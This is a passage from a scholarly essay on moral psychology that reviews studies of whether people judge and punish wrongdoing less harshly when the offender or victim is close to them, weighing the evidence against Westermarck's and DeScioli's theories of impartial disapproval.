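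They probably did think the act was wrong, since otherwise there would have been nothing to discipline him for. But their reasons cannot show that they thought it as wrong as they would have if a stranger had done it. A woman who thinks her friend's theft slightly less wrong than a stranger's has no reason to mention the difference unless she has compared the two cases. If closeness softened her judgment without her noticing, she would still cite loyalty and self-interest to explain her decision.

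In their first study, Baldwin and colleagues asked participants how much they were considering the harm that would come to other people. On a seven-point scale, Americans gave this harm almost a full point less consideration when the wrongdoer was close to them, whereas Japanese participants gave it the same consideration in both cases. People in both countries thought more about the harm to the wrongdoer when he was close to them. The study was asking how participants reached a decision, not how wrong they thought the act was. But on Smith's account, our sense of what an offender deserves comes from sympathy with his victim, so an observer who thinks less about the victim is likely to judge the offender more mildly.

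In *What We Would (but Shouldn't) Do for Those We Love*, Soter, Berg and colleagues (2021) studied whether people approve of their own partiality. The researchers distinguished what participants would do about a wrongdoer from what participants thought was morally right. According to *Double Standards in Moral Judgments Within Intimate Relationships*, an opinion piece that discusses the study, participants were more willing to protect someone close to them than they thought was morally right.

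This result matters for Westermarck's theory because people can act partially even when they judge impartially. Suppose the observer lies to the police about her brother's theft. If she condemns the theft as firmly as she would condemn a stranger's, and believes that any thief's sister ought to tell the truth, she judges both the theft and her own duty impartially. Her lie favours her brother, but it goes against her own judgment, and she may feel guilty about it.

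It is harder to say how many people would protect a friend but judge him as they would a stranger. Someone who expects to go too far in protecting a friend may still believe that friendship justifies some protection, and a person can accept that she ought to report her friend while thinking his offence less serious than a stranger's. Whether friends ought to act or judge leniently is a separate question from the extent to which they do. But since people distinguish what they would do from what is right, a researcher who measures moral judgment by willingness to report will exaggerate how partial that judgment is.

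### Anger and judgments of wrongness

*When the Ones We Love Misbehave* (Forbes and Stellar, 2022) examined the judgment itself by asking people how wrong an act was and how they felt about it. Participants read about invented offences, recalled real ones, reported offences they witnessed in daily life, or learned in a laboratory about something another person had supposedly done. When the wrongdoer was a romantic partner, friend or relative, participants felt less anger and other critical emotions, judged him more leniently, and had less desire to punish or criticise him.

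Forbes and Stellar add in SPSP's *Condemn or Condone*, their summary of the work, that participants judged the same act, such as plagiarising a university essay, as more ethical when someone close to them had done it. This is closer to showing partial moral judgment than anything in the research on reporting. Even if participants had only imagined better excuses for their friends, the partiality affected their verdict, not just what they were willing to do about the act.

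The daily reports cover 15 days and concern events that had just happened, so they do not depend on people predicting how they would react. The researchers also preregistered this study. Close others committed about half of the recorded acts, so leniency towards them would affect a large part of the wrongdoing people see. The weakness of the diaries, and of the recalled events, is that close others and strangers did not commit the same acts. We spend much more time with our friends than with any stranger, so we see more of their small lies and minor selfishness, while a stranger's behaviour may have to be outrageous before we notice it. Some of the apparent leniency towards friends could come from this difference.

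The laboratory study avoids the problem. Participants were paired with a partner, a friend or a stranger, and each received an admission, invented by the researchers, that the other had plagiarised, lied or behaved selfishly. The pattern was the same as in the other studies but weaker, according to *We are faster to forgive bad behavior in our loved ones*, an article on the news site Earth.com. We should expect a smaller effect if part of the difference in the other studies came from the acts people happened to remember. The effect may also have been smaller because these offences were mild, or because a stranger in the next room is harder to condemn than one in a story.

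In one respect, people reacted more strongly when someone they loved did wrong. They felt more shame, guilt and embarrassment, and there was some evidence that they judged themselves more harshly. This is hard to explain if affection simply weakens the moral emotions. Someone who is ashamed of her brother's theft still thinks it was wrong, but she seems to direct at herself part of the feeling she would have directed at a stranger.

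Baldwin and colleagues' findings on anger differ from Forbes and Stellar's. In Baldwin and colleagues' American sample, neither anger nor disgust depended reliably on whether the wrongdoer was close. Japanese participants were angrier at close wrongdoers than at distant ones, and this difference was about one point greater than in the United States on a seven-point scale.

The two teams may have measured different things. Forbes and Stellar report how angry people were with the wrongdoer, whereas Baldwin and colleagues asked how angry people felt at witnessing the act. A sister can be furious that the act happened, and that her brother did it, yet feel little hostility towards him. Only that hostility would count as resentment in Westermarck's sense. If this explanation is right, studies of moral anger need to specify its target, because affection may reduce hostility towards the wrongdoer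 and increase other kinds of anger. Culture might also explain the Japanese result, but it would not explain the difference between the American sample and Forbes and Stellar's participants.

### Punishment by the authorities and punishment by friends

Weidman and colleagues' participants said they would discipline their friends themselves. This could be an excuse for lying to the police or a real preference for one kind of punishment over another. *The Relational Nature of Punishment* (Tepe and Faber, 2026) reports five preregistered experiments on this question, with 2,170 participants. The wrongdoer harmed a third person and was either close to the participant or distant.

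People wanted authorities to give less punishment to someone close to them, but they punished that person more themselves and were more likely to confront him. These differences grew as the relationship became closer, and they held for offences of varying moral and criminal seriousness. A study of these people would therefore have found leniency if it measured only the wish for official punishment, but severity if it measured only confrontation.

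Research on everyday life suggests the same pattern for confrontation. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) collected 1,507 reports of broken norms from 257 people. People were more likely to confront offenders they valued and to gossip about those they valued less. What people do privately also varies. In Baldwin and colleagues' second study, 167 Americans and 171 Japanese described in their own words how they would react to a crime by someone close to them. Americans more often said they would ask the wrongdoer why he did it, or would help him, for example by warning him about the police. The Japanese were much more likely to say they would persuade him to put things right, for instance by giving himself up. The two groups were about equally likely to mention reporting him.

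Disapproval of a friend may be just as strong as disapproval of a stranger and merely take another form. A sister's weekly anger may hurt her brother more than a fine would, and she can make him repay the shop owner, which a court might not manage. Tepe and Faber also found that when someone close to us commits an offence, we feel blame towards both the offender and ourselves, so people do not simply let their friends off.

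However, people may punish a friend more than a stranger without disapproving more, because they have hardly any ways to punish a stranger. A woman can refuse to speak to her brother for a month, but a thief she has never met would not notice her silence. Researchers could control for this by comparing a friend with a colleague whom the observer sees as often but does not care for, so that she has similar opportunities to punish either. People also confront their friends for reasons that have little to do with retribution, such as keeping them out of prison or saving the friendship. Westermarck thought that disapproval includes a wish to make the offender suffer, which a sister may not have when she confronts her brother to keep him out of worse trouble.

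Tepe and Faber found that people took on the roles of both victim and perpetrator when someone close to them did wrong. If the observer feels that her brother has wronged her too, by deceiving her or disgracing the family, she may be punishing him partly for that, and this part of her anger would not be disinterested. She could be harsher in private with him than with a stranger and still disapprove less of what he did to the shop owner.

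Forbes and Stellar's results make it hard to believe that closeness changes only the form of disapproval. Their participants were less angry with wrongdoers close to them, judged their acts less wrong and had less desire to punish or criticise them. Tepe and Faber's participants, however, were more ready to confront and punish those close to them. The results may conflict less than they seem to, since someone can have less desire to punish a friend and still consider it their job to say something to him, which nobody would expect them to do with a stranger. On the present evidence, people probably judge a friend's offence somewhat more leniently and also deal with it privately when they would leave a stranger's to the authorities.

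The form of punishment matters to the victim because a private reprimand can express sincere disapproval and still leave the victim without redress. When a thief's sister decides what he deserves, nobody checks whether her penalty is proportionate or whether she imposes it at all. The shop owner he robbed may never learn that the thief was punished.

### Which reactions change most

To compare the measures properly, we need studies that took several of them from the same people, as Baldwin and colleagues' first study did. Among Americans, willingness to protect the wrongdoer rose by more than a point out of six when the wrongdoer was close to them, while anger and disgust each changed by less than a fifth of a point out of seven. In Japan, people were somewhat less willing to report someone close to them, even though they were angrier. Reporting can therefore change a good deal even when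 anger at the event does not weaken.

Judgments of wrongness matter more for Westermarck's theory, but there is less evidence about them. It comes mainly from Forbes and Stellar, who found leniency with all four of their methods. Soter and colleagues' participants did not consider all of their own protectiveness morally right, which suggests that moral judgment changes less than conduct. But they were judging what to do about an offence, not how bad it was, so the comparison is indirect.

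Punishment has no single place in such a ranking, because the wish for official punishment goes down as the willingness to punish personally goes up.

Partiality toward friends and relatives is by far the best documented in reporting, which is the weakest measure of disapproval. This gives sentimentalists some support, since an observer who would lie to protect her brother may still judge his act fairly. But judgments of wrongness also change, though by less, and this is harder to reconcile with impartial disapproval. People are also less likely to notice this change in themselves than to notice that they have lied.

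### What people predict and what they do

Most of these results come from people who were imagining a crime, and their predictions could be wrong in either direction. Weidman and colleagues suspect that participants underestimated how willing they would be to lie to the police for someone they love, as Matthew Warren reports in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*. Honesty is easier when the officer is imaginary. But people may also exaggerate their loyalty, because others admire it. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) reports four studies in which people who acted impartially generally seemed less moral than people who favoured someone close to them, so a participant who says that she would turn in her brother risks looking cold. The diaries don't rely on predictions, but they are still self-reports.

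Baldwin and colleagues did not register their designs or analyses in advance, and they recruited whoever was available on websites that pay people for short tasks. In their first study, 27 per cent of participants misranked the seriousness of at least one crime, but excluding them did not change the results. Ethan Kross of the University of Michigan co-authored most of the research on reporting described here, so the agreement between those studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. This makes the replication and the work by Forbes, Stellar, Tepe and Faber more valuable.

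The samples are also narrow. Japan contrasts usefully with the United States, but both are rich countries where calling the police is usually safe and a family can survive without one member's wages. Reporting a brother has far worse consequences where police beat suspects or where relatives are the only protection against hunger. People there might protect him much more often without judging his theft any differently. Alternatively, depending more on relatives might make them judge more leniently. The Japanese results went against a common assumption about societies that value the group, so a society's general character is a poor guide to what a study there would find.

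## Disapproval when the victim is close or the parties belong to different groups

Ties to the victim can bias disapproval too. In the invented ratings that illustrated the relationship-change test, the observer's friendship with the shop owner added 12 points to a rating of 70. The example assumed that a theft from a stranger would make the observer angry. Some psychologists doubt that it would, and if they are right, anger can't account for most of the 70 points.

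### Anger on behalf of strangers

The American psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of anger at injustice. People feel personal anger when someone harms them, and empathic anger when someone harms a person they care about. Moral outrage is anger at the violation of a moral standard, whoever the victim is, so it is the only kind that would pass the relationship-change test. Because people may describe any of the three as anger at something unfair, researchers try to tell them apart by varying who the victim is.

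In two experiments, Batson, Kennedy and colleagues (2007, *Anger at unfairness*) found that participants judged unfair treatment of another person to be as unfair as unfair treatment of themselves, even if the researchers had not encouraged them to feel empathy for that person. But they felt little anger unless they were the victim or cared about the victim.

O'Mara, Jackson and colleagues, including Batson, ran a follow-up, *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?* (2010), in which they fairly or unfairly excluded either the participant or a stranger from a favourable experience. The anger participants reported and their retaliation fitted personal anger and revenge, and the researchers concluded that others had exaggerated how common and powerful moral outrage is. Uehara and colleagues (2015), in *義憤か私憤か* ("Moral outrage or personal anger?"), thought this result might depend on whether the loss felt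 like real money. Their participants read about a division that affected either them or a stranger, in which 2,000 yen in cash, or twenty tickets worth the same amount, was split equally or unequally. They showed only personal anger with both cash and tickets.

These were minor injustices. In 2009, Batson and two colleagues looked for moral outrage at a much graver wrong. Fukuno (福野) describes their experiment in *被害者が同胞だから怒るのか* ("Are we angry because the victim is a compatriot?"). American students read that al-Qaeda had tortured a soldier in Iraq, who was either American or Sri Lankan. They judged the torture equally wrong in both cases but were angrier when the soldier was American.

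Westermarck would have expected the difference in anger, since he held that we feel disinterested resentment only on behalf of people for whom we have some affection. He could explain the equal verdicts by saying that the students applied a label they had learned, as he thought we do in most moral judgments. But then people judge wrongs to strangers mainly by rule, and what they feel at the time contributes little. Batson's results therefore suggest that verdicts can be more impartial than the anger that sentimentalists think produces them.

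Fukuno had several objections to the torture experiment. The event took place abroad, where students may hesitate to apply their own country's standards. The torturers were always foreigners, so the students' anger may have depended on a foreigner attacking a compatriot. And people may half expect soldiers to suffer in a war, since soldiers also kill. Fukuno therefore gave 196 Japanese students a fictional newspaper report of a man who lured a schoolgirl into his car and killed her in Japan. The killer and the girl were each either Japanese or Slovenian. The students rated their anger from 1 to 5, with these averages:

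| | Japanese victim | Slovenian victim |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese killer | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| Slovenian killer | 3.72 | 3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the students were somewhat angrier with a Slovenian killer when the girl was Japanese, which is the same direction as in Batson's experiment. This difference is about a third of a standard deviation, which a study with about fifty students per version would often miss. Fukuno also warns that finding no difference does not prove that the students felt moral outrage. Their judgments of wrongness averaged 4.83 out of 5, which left hardly any room for a bias to appear.

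In *What elicits third-party anger?*, Landmann and Hess (2016) found stronger evidence that people can be angry about the wrong itself. They gave 138 visitors to a university open day in Berlin a newspaper story about an elderly couple who bought an investment fund on a bank assistant's advice. In one version, the assistant knew the fund was risky and earned a premium for selling it. In another, even experts had not known of the risk. The couple either lost a lot of money or waited until the fund recovered and got everything back.

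Readers were angrier with the dishonest assistant (3.24 out of 5) than with the honest one (2.39). They were more compassionate when the couple lost money, but not reliably angrier. The effect of dishonesty does not count against Batson, because the honest version contains hardly anyone to be angry with. The loss's lack of effect on anger is more of a problem for him, because people who were angry only on the couple's behalf should have been less angry when the couple came to no harm.

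A second study, with 89 psychology students, suggests that closeness to the victims also matters. In one story, researchers had reported an ineffective drug as successful. Students were much angrier if the researchers had faked the results (3.39) than if they had made a mistake (2.12). They were also angrier if the drug was for high blood pressure (3.09) than if it was for wrinkles (2.49). They felt closer to the patients with high blood pressure, and when Landmann and Hess took this into account, the difference in anger between the two drugs was no longer reliable. It seems that people do get angry about wrongs to strangers, and get angrier when they feel closer to them.

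Even people with no tie to the victims may have something to gain from anger at a wrongdoer. *A Cleansing Fire* (2017) reports five studies of outrage at corporations that exploit workers or destroy the environment. People who felt guilty themselves expressed more outrage and more support for punishment. The proposed explanation is that outrage at others relieves guilt and helps people keep seeing themselves as moral.

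### When the observer is the victim

At the other extreme, the observer is the victim. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025) describes three studies of how people judge wrongs in their own relationships. In the first, 454 Chinese participants imagined that their parents, superiors, colleagues or salespeople had treated them badly, and rated eight such acts from 1 to 7. In one case, the participant did 80 per cent of a job but received half the pay. Participants thought the acts least immoral when parents committed them and most immoral when salespeople did. The gap between these two ratings was probably between 0.3 and 1 point.

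The third study compared 301 Chinese participants with 273 Americans. The Chinese participants judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more strictly than the Americans did, but judged parents less strictly. The relationship therefore affected the Chinese participants' judgments more.

The Chinese participants were not necessarily more partial. When the observer is the victim, her relationship to the wrongdoer is also the victim's, so researchers cannot vary one without varying the other. A daughter whose father takes half the pay may forgive him because she loves him. Or she may think, like the outsiders in Earp and colleagues' study, that different relationships have different rules, in which case she should judge other people's fathers just as mildly.

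The later studies also call for some caution. The published results give the same confidence interval for the second and third studies, although one used a seven-point scale and the other a hundred-point scale, so at least one interval must be wrong. The wording of the sample item in the second study is also ambiguous. It has "your parents" do something to "Person B", and some participants may have taken Person B to be someone else.

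### Paying to punish for a stranger

People sometimes act on their disapproval of wrongs that do not affect them. Seubert and Böckler (2025), in *Evaluation of third-party punishment depends on its type and severity*, give the example of a bystander who rebukes a commuter for pushing past someone to board a bus. Such third-party punishment looks like good evidence of disinterested disapproval when the punisher gives something up to do it. They estimate that about half of the participants in economic experiments will pay to punish someone who has been unfair.

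Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher set out the standard version of the experiment in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). One player received 100 points and could give some of them to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend them on punishing the first. Each point spent took three from the first player. Almost two-thirds of these third parties punished players who gave away less than half, and they punished more the less a player gave. In further experiments, people who had themselves received too little punished much more heavily than uninvolved third parties did.

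Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough argued in *Do humans really punish altruistically?* (2013) that the design of third-party punishment experiments produces much of the punishment. A third party who has nothing to do except punish may infer that the experimenter expects her to do it. Many experiments also ask her to decide in advance how she would respond to every possible division, so she must predict how angry she would be. In an experiment designed to avoid these problems, victims of unfairness punished but witnesses did not. The witnesses reported more envy of the selfish player's gains than anger at his unfairness. Another experiment suggested that people overestimate how strongly they would react to a situation they only imagine.

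If the witnesses really feel envy, that is awkward for Westermarck. Envy is hostility towards someone who has done well, and a witness could feel it just as strongly if the selfish player had won the money in a lottery.

Pedersen, William McAuliffe and McCullough then compared different victims in *The unresponsive avenger* (2018). In five experiments, a stranger insulted the participant, the participant's friend or another stranger, and the participant could retaliate but was given little prompting to do so. Participants got angry and punished the stranger when he had insulted them. They were less angry and punished him less when he had insulted their friend. When he had insulted another stranger, they were modestly angry but did not punish him, except in one experiment where they may have done so to avoid the experimenter's disapproval.

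This comes close to the missing half of the relationship-change test, because the insults were similar and the main difference was the victim's tie to the observer. It is good evidence that retaliation is partial, but weaker evidence that moral judgment is, since a bystander may think an insult very wrong and still leave the response to the person insulted. The modest anger also supports Landmann and Hess against the view that people feel little about wrongs to strangers.

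People may also punish without being very angry. Landmann and Hess asked readers to choose between hypothetical payments, and readers could give up as much as 60 euros to deprive the bank assistant of 120. In the first study, they punished the dishonest assistant more, but their anger did not explain why, although it did explain punishment in the drug story. Perhaps some of them were applying a rule about what dishonest people deserve.

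Punishing can also benefit the punisher. Seubert and Böckler cite experiments in which people trusted and rewarded those who punished on others' behalf more than those who did nothing, though punishers can also seem aggressive and frightening. Their own participants preferred mild punishments to severe ones. An observer who wants to look principled therefore has some reason to punish, but also some reason to keep the punishment mild.

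Children might help to settle whether this is the main motive. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026), a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, favors moral commitment over strategic self-interest in the long debate between the two explanations. Young children probably think less than adults do about how punishing affects their reputation, so strategy is a less plausible explanation for their punishing. But they are used to adults watching whether they behave well, and Pedersen's worry about experimental pressure applies to them at least as much. Even a child who genuinely cares about fairness may care more about fairness to her friends.

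### Punishment within and between groups

Most people an observer judges fall somewhere between friends and complete outsiders. They may be strangers who share her language, religion or politics. Helen Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr studied such ties in *Parochial altruism in humans* (2006), using a three-player game with members of two indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. Either all three players came from the same group, or one was an outsider. The outsider could be the player who divided the money, the recipient or the potential punisher.

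Punishers protected recipients in their own group much more than recipients in the other group, whichever group the selfish player came from. Like Westermarck's tribesman, they seem to have cared most about who was wronged. Players who divided the money expected more leniency from a punisher in their own group, and were more selfish when they had one.

Moving the recipient to another group also changes the recipient's tie to the selfish player, and a punisher might think that people owe less to outsiders. For Westermarck's purposes, the best comparison is therefore between games in which the selfish player and the recipient shared a group and only the punisher's group differed. Since punishers mainly protected members of their own group, they were probably harsher when both players belonged to it than when both were outsiders. A rule about what people owe to members of their own group could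 not explain that difference, because the selfish player broke it equally in both games.

Other experiments have had less consistent results. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, note that third parties often punish outsiders more harshly, but sometimes punish members of their own group more, for instance when they are certain of their guilt. An offender can embarrass his own group, as a brother can embarrass his sister. Earlier studies in which victims did the punishing also had mixed results.

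Loustau and colleagues studied victims and compared punishing someone with refusing to deal with them again. In their first study, 659 Americans joined "Team Cat" or "Team Owl" according to the first word they found in a puzzle. Another player, the divider, then split a dollar with them by choosing between two lotteries. The selfish lottery gave the divider a two-thirds chance of keeping the whole dollar and a one-third chance of an equal split, and the fair lottery reversed these odds. The outcome could therefore be more or less fair than the divider intended.

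Participants in one condition could raise or lower the other player's payment by up to 30 cents, at no cost to themselves. On average they took away 1 cent from members of their own team and 3 cents from members of the other team. The difference was reliable but tiny compared with the effect of what the player had done. Participants added 10 cents on average after a fair choice and an equal split, and took away 14 cents after a selfish choice that left them with nothing. In the other condition, participants chose whether to play again with the same person, and that person's team made no reliable difference to their choice.

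A second study replaced the teams with a real division, over abortion. Six hundred Americans stated their position and then played with someone who agreed with them, someone who disagreed and someone neutral. Victims could now only take away 30 cents or do nothing. They punished 29 per cent of the time when the other player agreed with them, 33 per cent when he was neutral and 42 per cent when he disagreed. The corresponding figures for refusing to play again were 44, 45 and 47 per cent.

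Loustau and colleagues conclude that hostility to opponents explains the bias better than affection for allies. They treat the difference between allies and neutral players as unreliable, although it passes the usual threshold for statistical significance in one of their models. They suggest that people punish to enforce norms and mark group boundaries, but choose partners with their own welfare in mind, for which a player's intentions matter more than his politics. But in their design, a new partner always came from the same group as the rejected one, so rejecting an opponent only brought another opponent. This may have hidden a wish to avoid opponents.

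Some of the extra punishment was not a response to wrongdoing. When a player had chosen fairly and the money had come out equal, participants punished or rejected 12 per cent of opponents but only 4 per cent of allies. Opponents also fared worse after selfish choices, but the difference was proportionally much smaller. When the player had chosen selfishly and kept everything, the rates were 79 per cent for opponents and 71 per cent for allies. A researcher who looked only at selfish players would have attributed the whole gap to biased disapproval of selfishness, but at least part of it seems to be plain dislike.

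The punishers were the victims, so their anger was not disinterested even when they punished an ally. The study shows that group membership can increase people's resentment of wrongs done to them. The punishers in Bernhard and colleagues' study had lost nothing, so their behaviour is better evidence about moral disapproval.

### Wrongs far away and long ago

Hume thought that we condemn a vice in China or ancient Greece as much as one at home, even if we feel less strongly about it. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tested the opposite prediction, that distant wrongs seem less wrong, in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*. They argue that evolution should have produced this bias because condemning people is risky and mostly brings benefits within one's own community, where others notice and remember it.

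They recruited people on the streets of Seoul and Los Angeles and read them six stories, including a theft from a stranger, an unprovoked attack on a wife and a false accusation. The final samples were 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good). They then rated it again on the supposition that it had happened in a distant society, that it had happened long ago, or that community leaders had said such acts were not bad. These are the average ratings:

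| | Los Angeles | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| In a distant society | 2.23 | 2.61 |
| In the distant past | 2.31 | 2.64 |
| Leaders say it is not bad | 2.43 | 2.38 |

All of the changes were reliable. Distance mattered more in Seoul than in Los Angeles, as Holbrook and colleagues had tentatively expected. An earlier project had found that people in seven other societies, from Californian cities to small farming communities in Bolivia and Fiji, also judged wrongs less severely when the wrongs happened far away or long ago. The approval of local leaders had a reliable effect in four of those seven societies.

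The effects are small, however. A shift from 1.98 to 2.23 on a nine-point scale still leaves the act rated very bad, so Hume was nearly right about the verdict. The method may also exaggerate the effects. Every participant rated the original story first and then considered a change to it, which may have suggested that the change ought to matter. The original ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, so participants who changed their answers had little room to move except towards leniency.

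Distance may affect what participants assume about the wrongdoer as well as their ties to the people involved. A participant may suppose that people in a remote society have different customs, or that a medieval husband did not know any better. If so, she is excusing the wrongdoer for his ignorance, and she could consistently expect people in that society to excuse hers. A better study would specify that the distant community had the same rules as the participant's own and that the wrongdoer knew them.

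### Judges in court

Judges have training, written rules and a duty to treat everyone alike, so if their decisions are still partial, partiality is unlikely to be only a weakness of untrained observers. When courts assign cases more or less at random, comparing judges also comes close to the relationship-change test, because the facts of the cases and the ties between the parties are similar on average and only the judge's own ties differ.

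Moses Shayo and Asaf Zussman used this fact in *Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism* (2011). They studied decisions of Israeli small-claims courts from 2000 to 2004, a period that included the second Palestinian uprising. A claim was about 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to succeed if the judge and plaintiff were both Jewish or both Arab. The bias was strongly associated with the amount of terrorism near the court in the year before the decision.

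Elliott Ash and colleagues found a very different result in *In-group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, a study of more than five million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. They used an algorithm to infer the religion and gender of judges and defendants from their names. On average, defendants did practically no better before a judge of their own religion or gender. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect even a fifth as large as those in most earlier research. They also found no bias when the defendant and the victim had different identities. Judges did show a small bias towards their own religion during Ramadan, and they favoured defendants who shared their surname, which can indicate caste, if the surname was rare. Such matches were too uncommon to affect the overall result much.

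Open conflict may explain the difference. Violence near the court makes a judge more aware of his own group, and Shayo and Zussman's findings on terrorism fit this well. Religious tension is also common in India, but it may not have been as close to the courts' daily business as bombings were in Israel during those years. This explanation resembles Smith's view that faction corrupts moral feeling. It implies that the same judge could be nearly impartial in quiet times and noticeably partial a year later if violence broke out.

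Small-claims and criminal courts also work differently. In a small-claims case, two private people tell conflicting stories, usually without lawyers, and the judge must quickly decide whom to believe. A judge may favour a plaintiff from his own group because he finds that plaintiff more credible, without disapproving any more of what the defendant did. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and the law defines the offence and what the prosecution must prove, which may leave less room for sympathy.

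Selective publication may explain part of the contrast. Journals are more likely to publish a striking bias than its absence, and small samples produce striking results by chance more often. The earlier literature as a whole would then overstate bias in courts, though this does not explain why the Israeli bias followed the violence. Errors in the Indian study could have the opposite effect, since an algorithm that misclassifies some names will make a real bias look smaller. However, it would have to misclassify a great many names to hide an effect as large as the Israeli one.

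Even a precise estimate of zero does not rule out injustice. Suppose that Hindu and Muslim judges were harsher on Muslim defendants to the same degree. The judge's religion would then make no difference, and the estimate would be zero even though the courts treated Muslims unfairly. Police may also bring weaker cases against one group than another before any judge is involved.

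## Why disapproval claims to be impartial, and what makes it more so

A woman who hears about a theft expects strangers to share her disapproval, even though it varies with her ties to the people involved. Nobody requires her to be impartial, as the law requires judges to be. Grief also depends on our ties to others, but we do not expect strangers to share it. A theory of disapproval should explain why people treat the two differently.

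### Westermarck's answer: custom

Westermarck thought disapproval became impartial in form because it began as a public emotion. In his view, the first moral judgments expressed what a whole community felt when someone broke one of its customs. A custom is a shared habit that is also a rule, because others usually disapprove of people who depart from it. It binds every member of the group, whatever they prefer. If custom forbids theft, a thief breaks it whether he robs me, my friend or someone I dislike. People who learned to condemn breaches of custom therefore learned to condemn without reference to their own position.

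Westermarck also held that a custom is a moral rule only because people disapprove when someone breaks it. This need not make his account circular, because people could have been angry together at certain acts before they had any idea of impartiality. Once they had turned this shared anger into a rule and taught it to their children, individuals could compare their own anger with the rule.

A custom can apply to everyone and still favour some people. Westermarck suggested that powerful men may have forbidden certain acts because those acts harmed them or their friends, and that the oppression of women stems partly from men's selfishness. He thought such a rule becomes moral once people lose sight of its selfish origin, and that even those it harms usually accept it. In support, he cited William Marsden's report that a poor man among the Rejangs of Sumatra never considered his own life as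 valuable as a rich man's. This is weak evidence of what the Rejang poor felt, because Marsden was a colonial official and poor people have good reasons to hide their opinions from officials. But Westermarck's explanation does show why he required only apparent impartiality, since someone who sincerely believes in an unfair custom is not knowingly favouring anyone.

Westermarck's account also leaves room for dissent. He observed that people who rejected their community's morality often did so because they thought public feeling only looked impartial. An opponent of slavery can thus learn from custom that moral judgments should be impartial, and then object that the custom of slavery fails that standard.

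Custom explains less well why anyone would apply a rule to a friend. Everyone in a village may agree that thieves must repay what they stole, but a thief's sister may still say that he only borrowed it. If all the villagers excused their own relatives this way, the rule would be worded generally, but its enforcement would depend on family ties. Westermarck says that anyone who breaks a custom faces a threat, but somebody has to carry it out, and in a small community that person probably knows the offender.

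### Taking the same side

In *Mysteries of morality* (2009), DeScioli and Kurzban argued that evolutionary theories had focused on why people behave well and neglected why they condemn others. They listed impartiality among the features of condemnation that still needed explaining, and proposed an explanation in *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013).

The theory starts with the bystanders to a dispute. Bystanders often have ties to both sides, and both sides want their support. Whichever side a bystander chooses, she may damage a relationship, and how much she loses by it depends on what the other bystanders do.

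She could support the more powerful side. If everyone does this, they all join the same side and the fight ends quickly, but powerful people learn that they can take what they like. She could support her friend instead, which protects the weak a little better. But the other side has friends too, so the group tends to split into camps of similar size. *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) cites ethnographic research on small societies in which trivial squabbles grew into brawls among hundreds of people. Finally, she could side against whoever did the greater wrong. If the bystanders share moral rules, they will all choose the same side. And because different people break the rules on different occasions, nobody can count on winning every time.

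A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Six people hear that a thief has robbed a shop owner. Three of them are friends of the thief and three are friends of the owner. Each gains 2 points by supporting her own friend and loses 1 point for every bystander on the opposite side. The table gives the result for each person:

| | Each friend of the thief | Each friend of the owner |
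|---|---|---|
| Everyone supports their own friend | −1 | −1 |
| Everyone sides against the thief | 0 | 2 |

When everyone is loyal to their friends, each person gains 2 points and loses 3, for a total of −1. When everyone sides against the thief, nobody has any opponents, so the thief's friends give up their 2 points but still do better, with 0. A friend who defended him alone would gain 2 points but lose 5 to her five opponents, ending up with −3. Someone who is the victim's friend as often as the wrongdoer's would average 1 point per dispute if everyone followed the rule of siding against the wrongdoer, and −1 if everyone was loyal.

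But loyalty is also stable. If one friend of the thief deserts him while everyone else stays loyal, she gives up 2 points and still has two opponents, which leaves her with −2 instead of −1. A group can therefore keep feuding even though all its members would be better off with a shared rule. DeScioli accepts this and describes status, alliances and moral rules as different equilibria, meaning patterns in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. He thinks people settle disputes differently in different areas of life.

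Impartiality would break down in this example if the observer had a strong enough tie to the thief. Suppose he is her brother, and supporting him is worth 6 points to her. She would get 1 point for defending him against the other five bystanders and 0 for joining them, so she would defend him. With n bystanders in all, she will side with the others only if her tie to the thief is worth less than n − 1 points. DeScioli likewise says in *Morality*, a Center for Humans and Nature essay for general readers, that people are not always impartial, because they weigh their relationships against what they would lose by opposing other bystanders.

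If this theory is right, people will be most partial towards those closest to them, and more partial when few others know about the offence. An offender's sister who is the only witness, for example, can take the offender's side without opposing other bystanders. The theory fits the evidence that people expect to protect friends and relatives from the police, although the experiments were not designed to test it. A useful test would be to repeat them while varying how many other people had seen the crime.

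The theory explains why people claim to be impartial better than it explains why they would actually be impartial. An accuser needs supporters, and most of them will not care whom she dislikes, so she has to appeal to a rule they share. DeScioli says that observers must at least appear to compromise their personal relationships. An observer who could convincingly appear impartial while favouring her friends would do better still, so we should expect people to make many self-serving arguments about who broke which rule. DeScioli cites experiments in which people advocated the moral rules that benefited them most.

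In *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment*, DeScioli and Kimbrough (2018) studied how people choose sides when real money is at stake. Each player in a group of eight ranked the others by her loyalty to them. When two players fought over a prize, each of the others automatically supported the one she had ranked higher, and the player with more supporters won. Participants quickly formed alliances, especially when they had more information about each other's loyalties. When they could send public messages, some groups agreed to take turns being ranked highest, which shared out the winnings and kept everyone on the same side.

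The players in these disputes had done nothing wrong, so the experiment could not show whether moral judgment brings bystanders together. But it suggests that people readily take sides out of loyalty and that they may need to talk to each other before they can adopt a rule that treats everyone alike.

### Killing one brother to save five

A rival view is that moral rules are rough guides to helping the people we care about. Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein (2012) tested this view in *Hamilton vs. Kant* by asking 1,290 participants whether they would kill one person to save five others. The six people were all strangers to the participant, all friends or all brothers. If the rule against killing served to protect those we care about, participants should have been least willing to break it with their brothers. Instead, they were more willing to kill a brother or a friend than a stranger.

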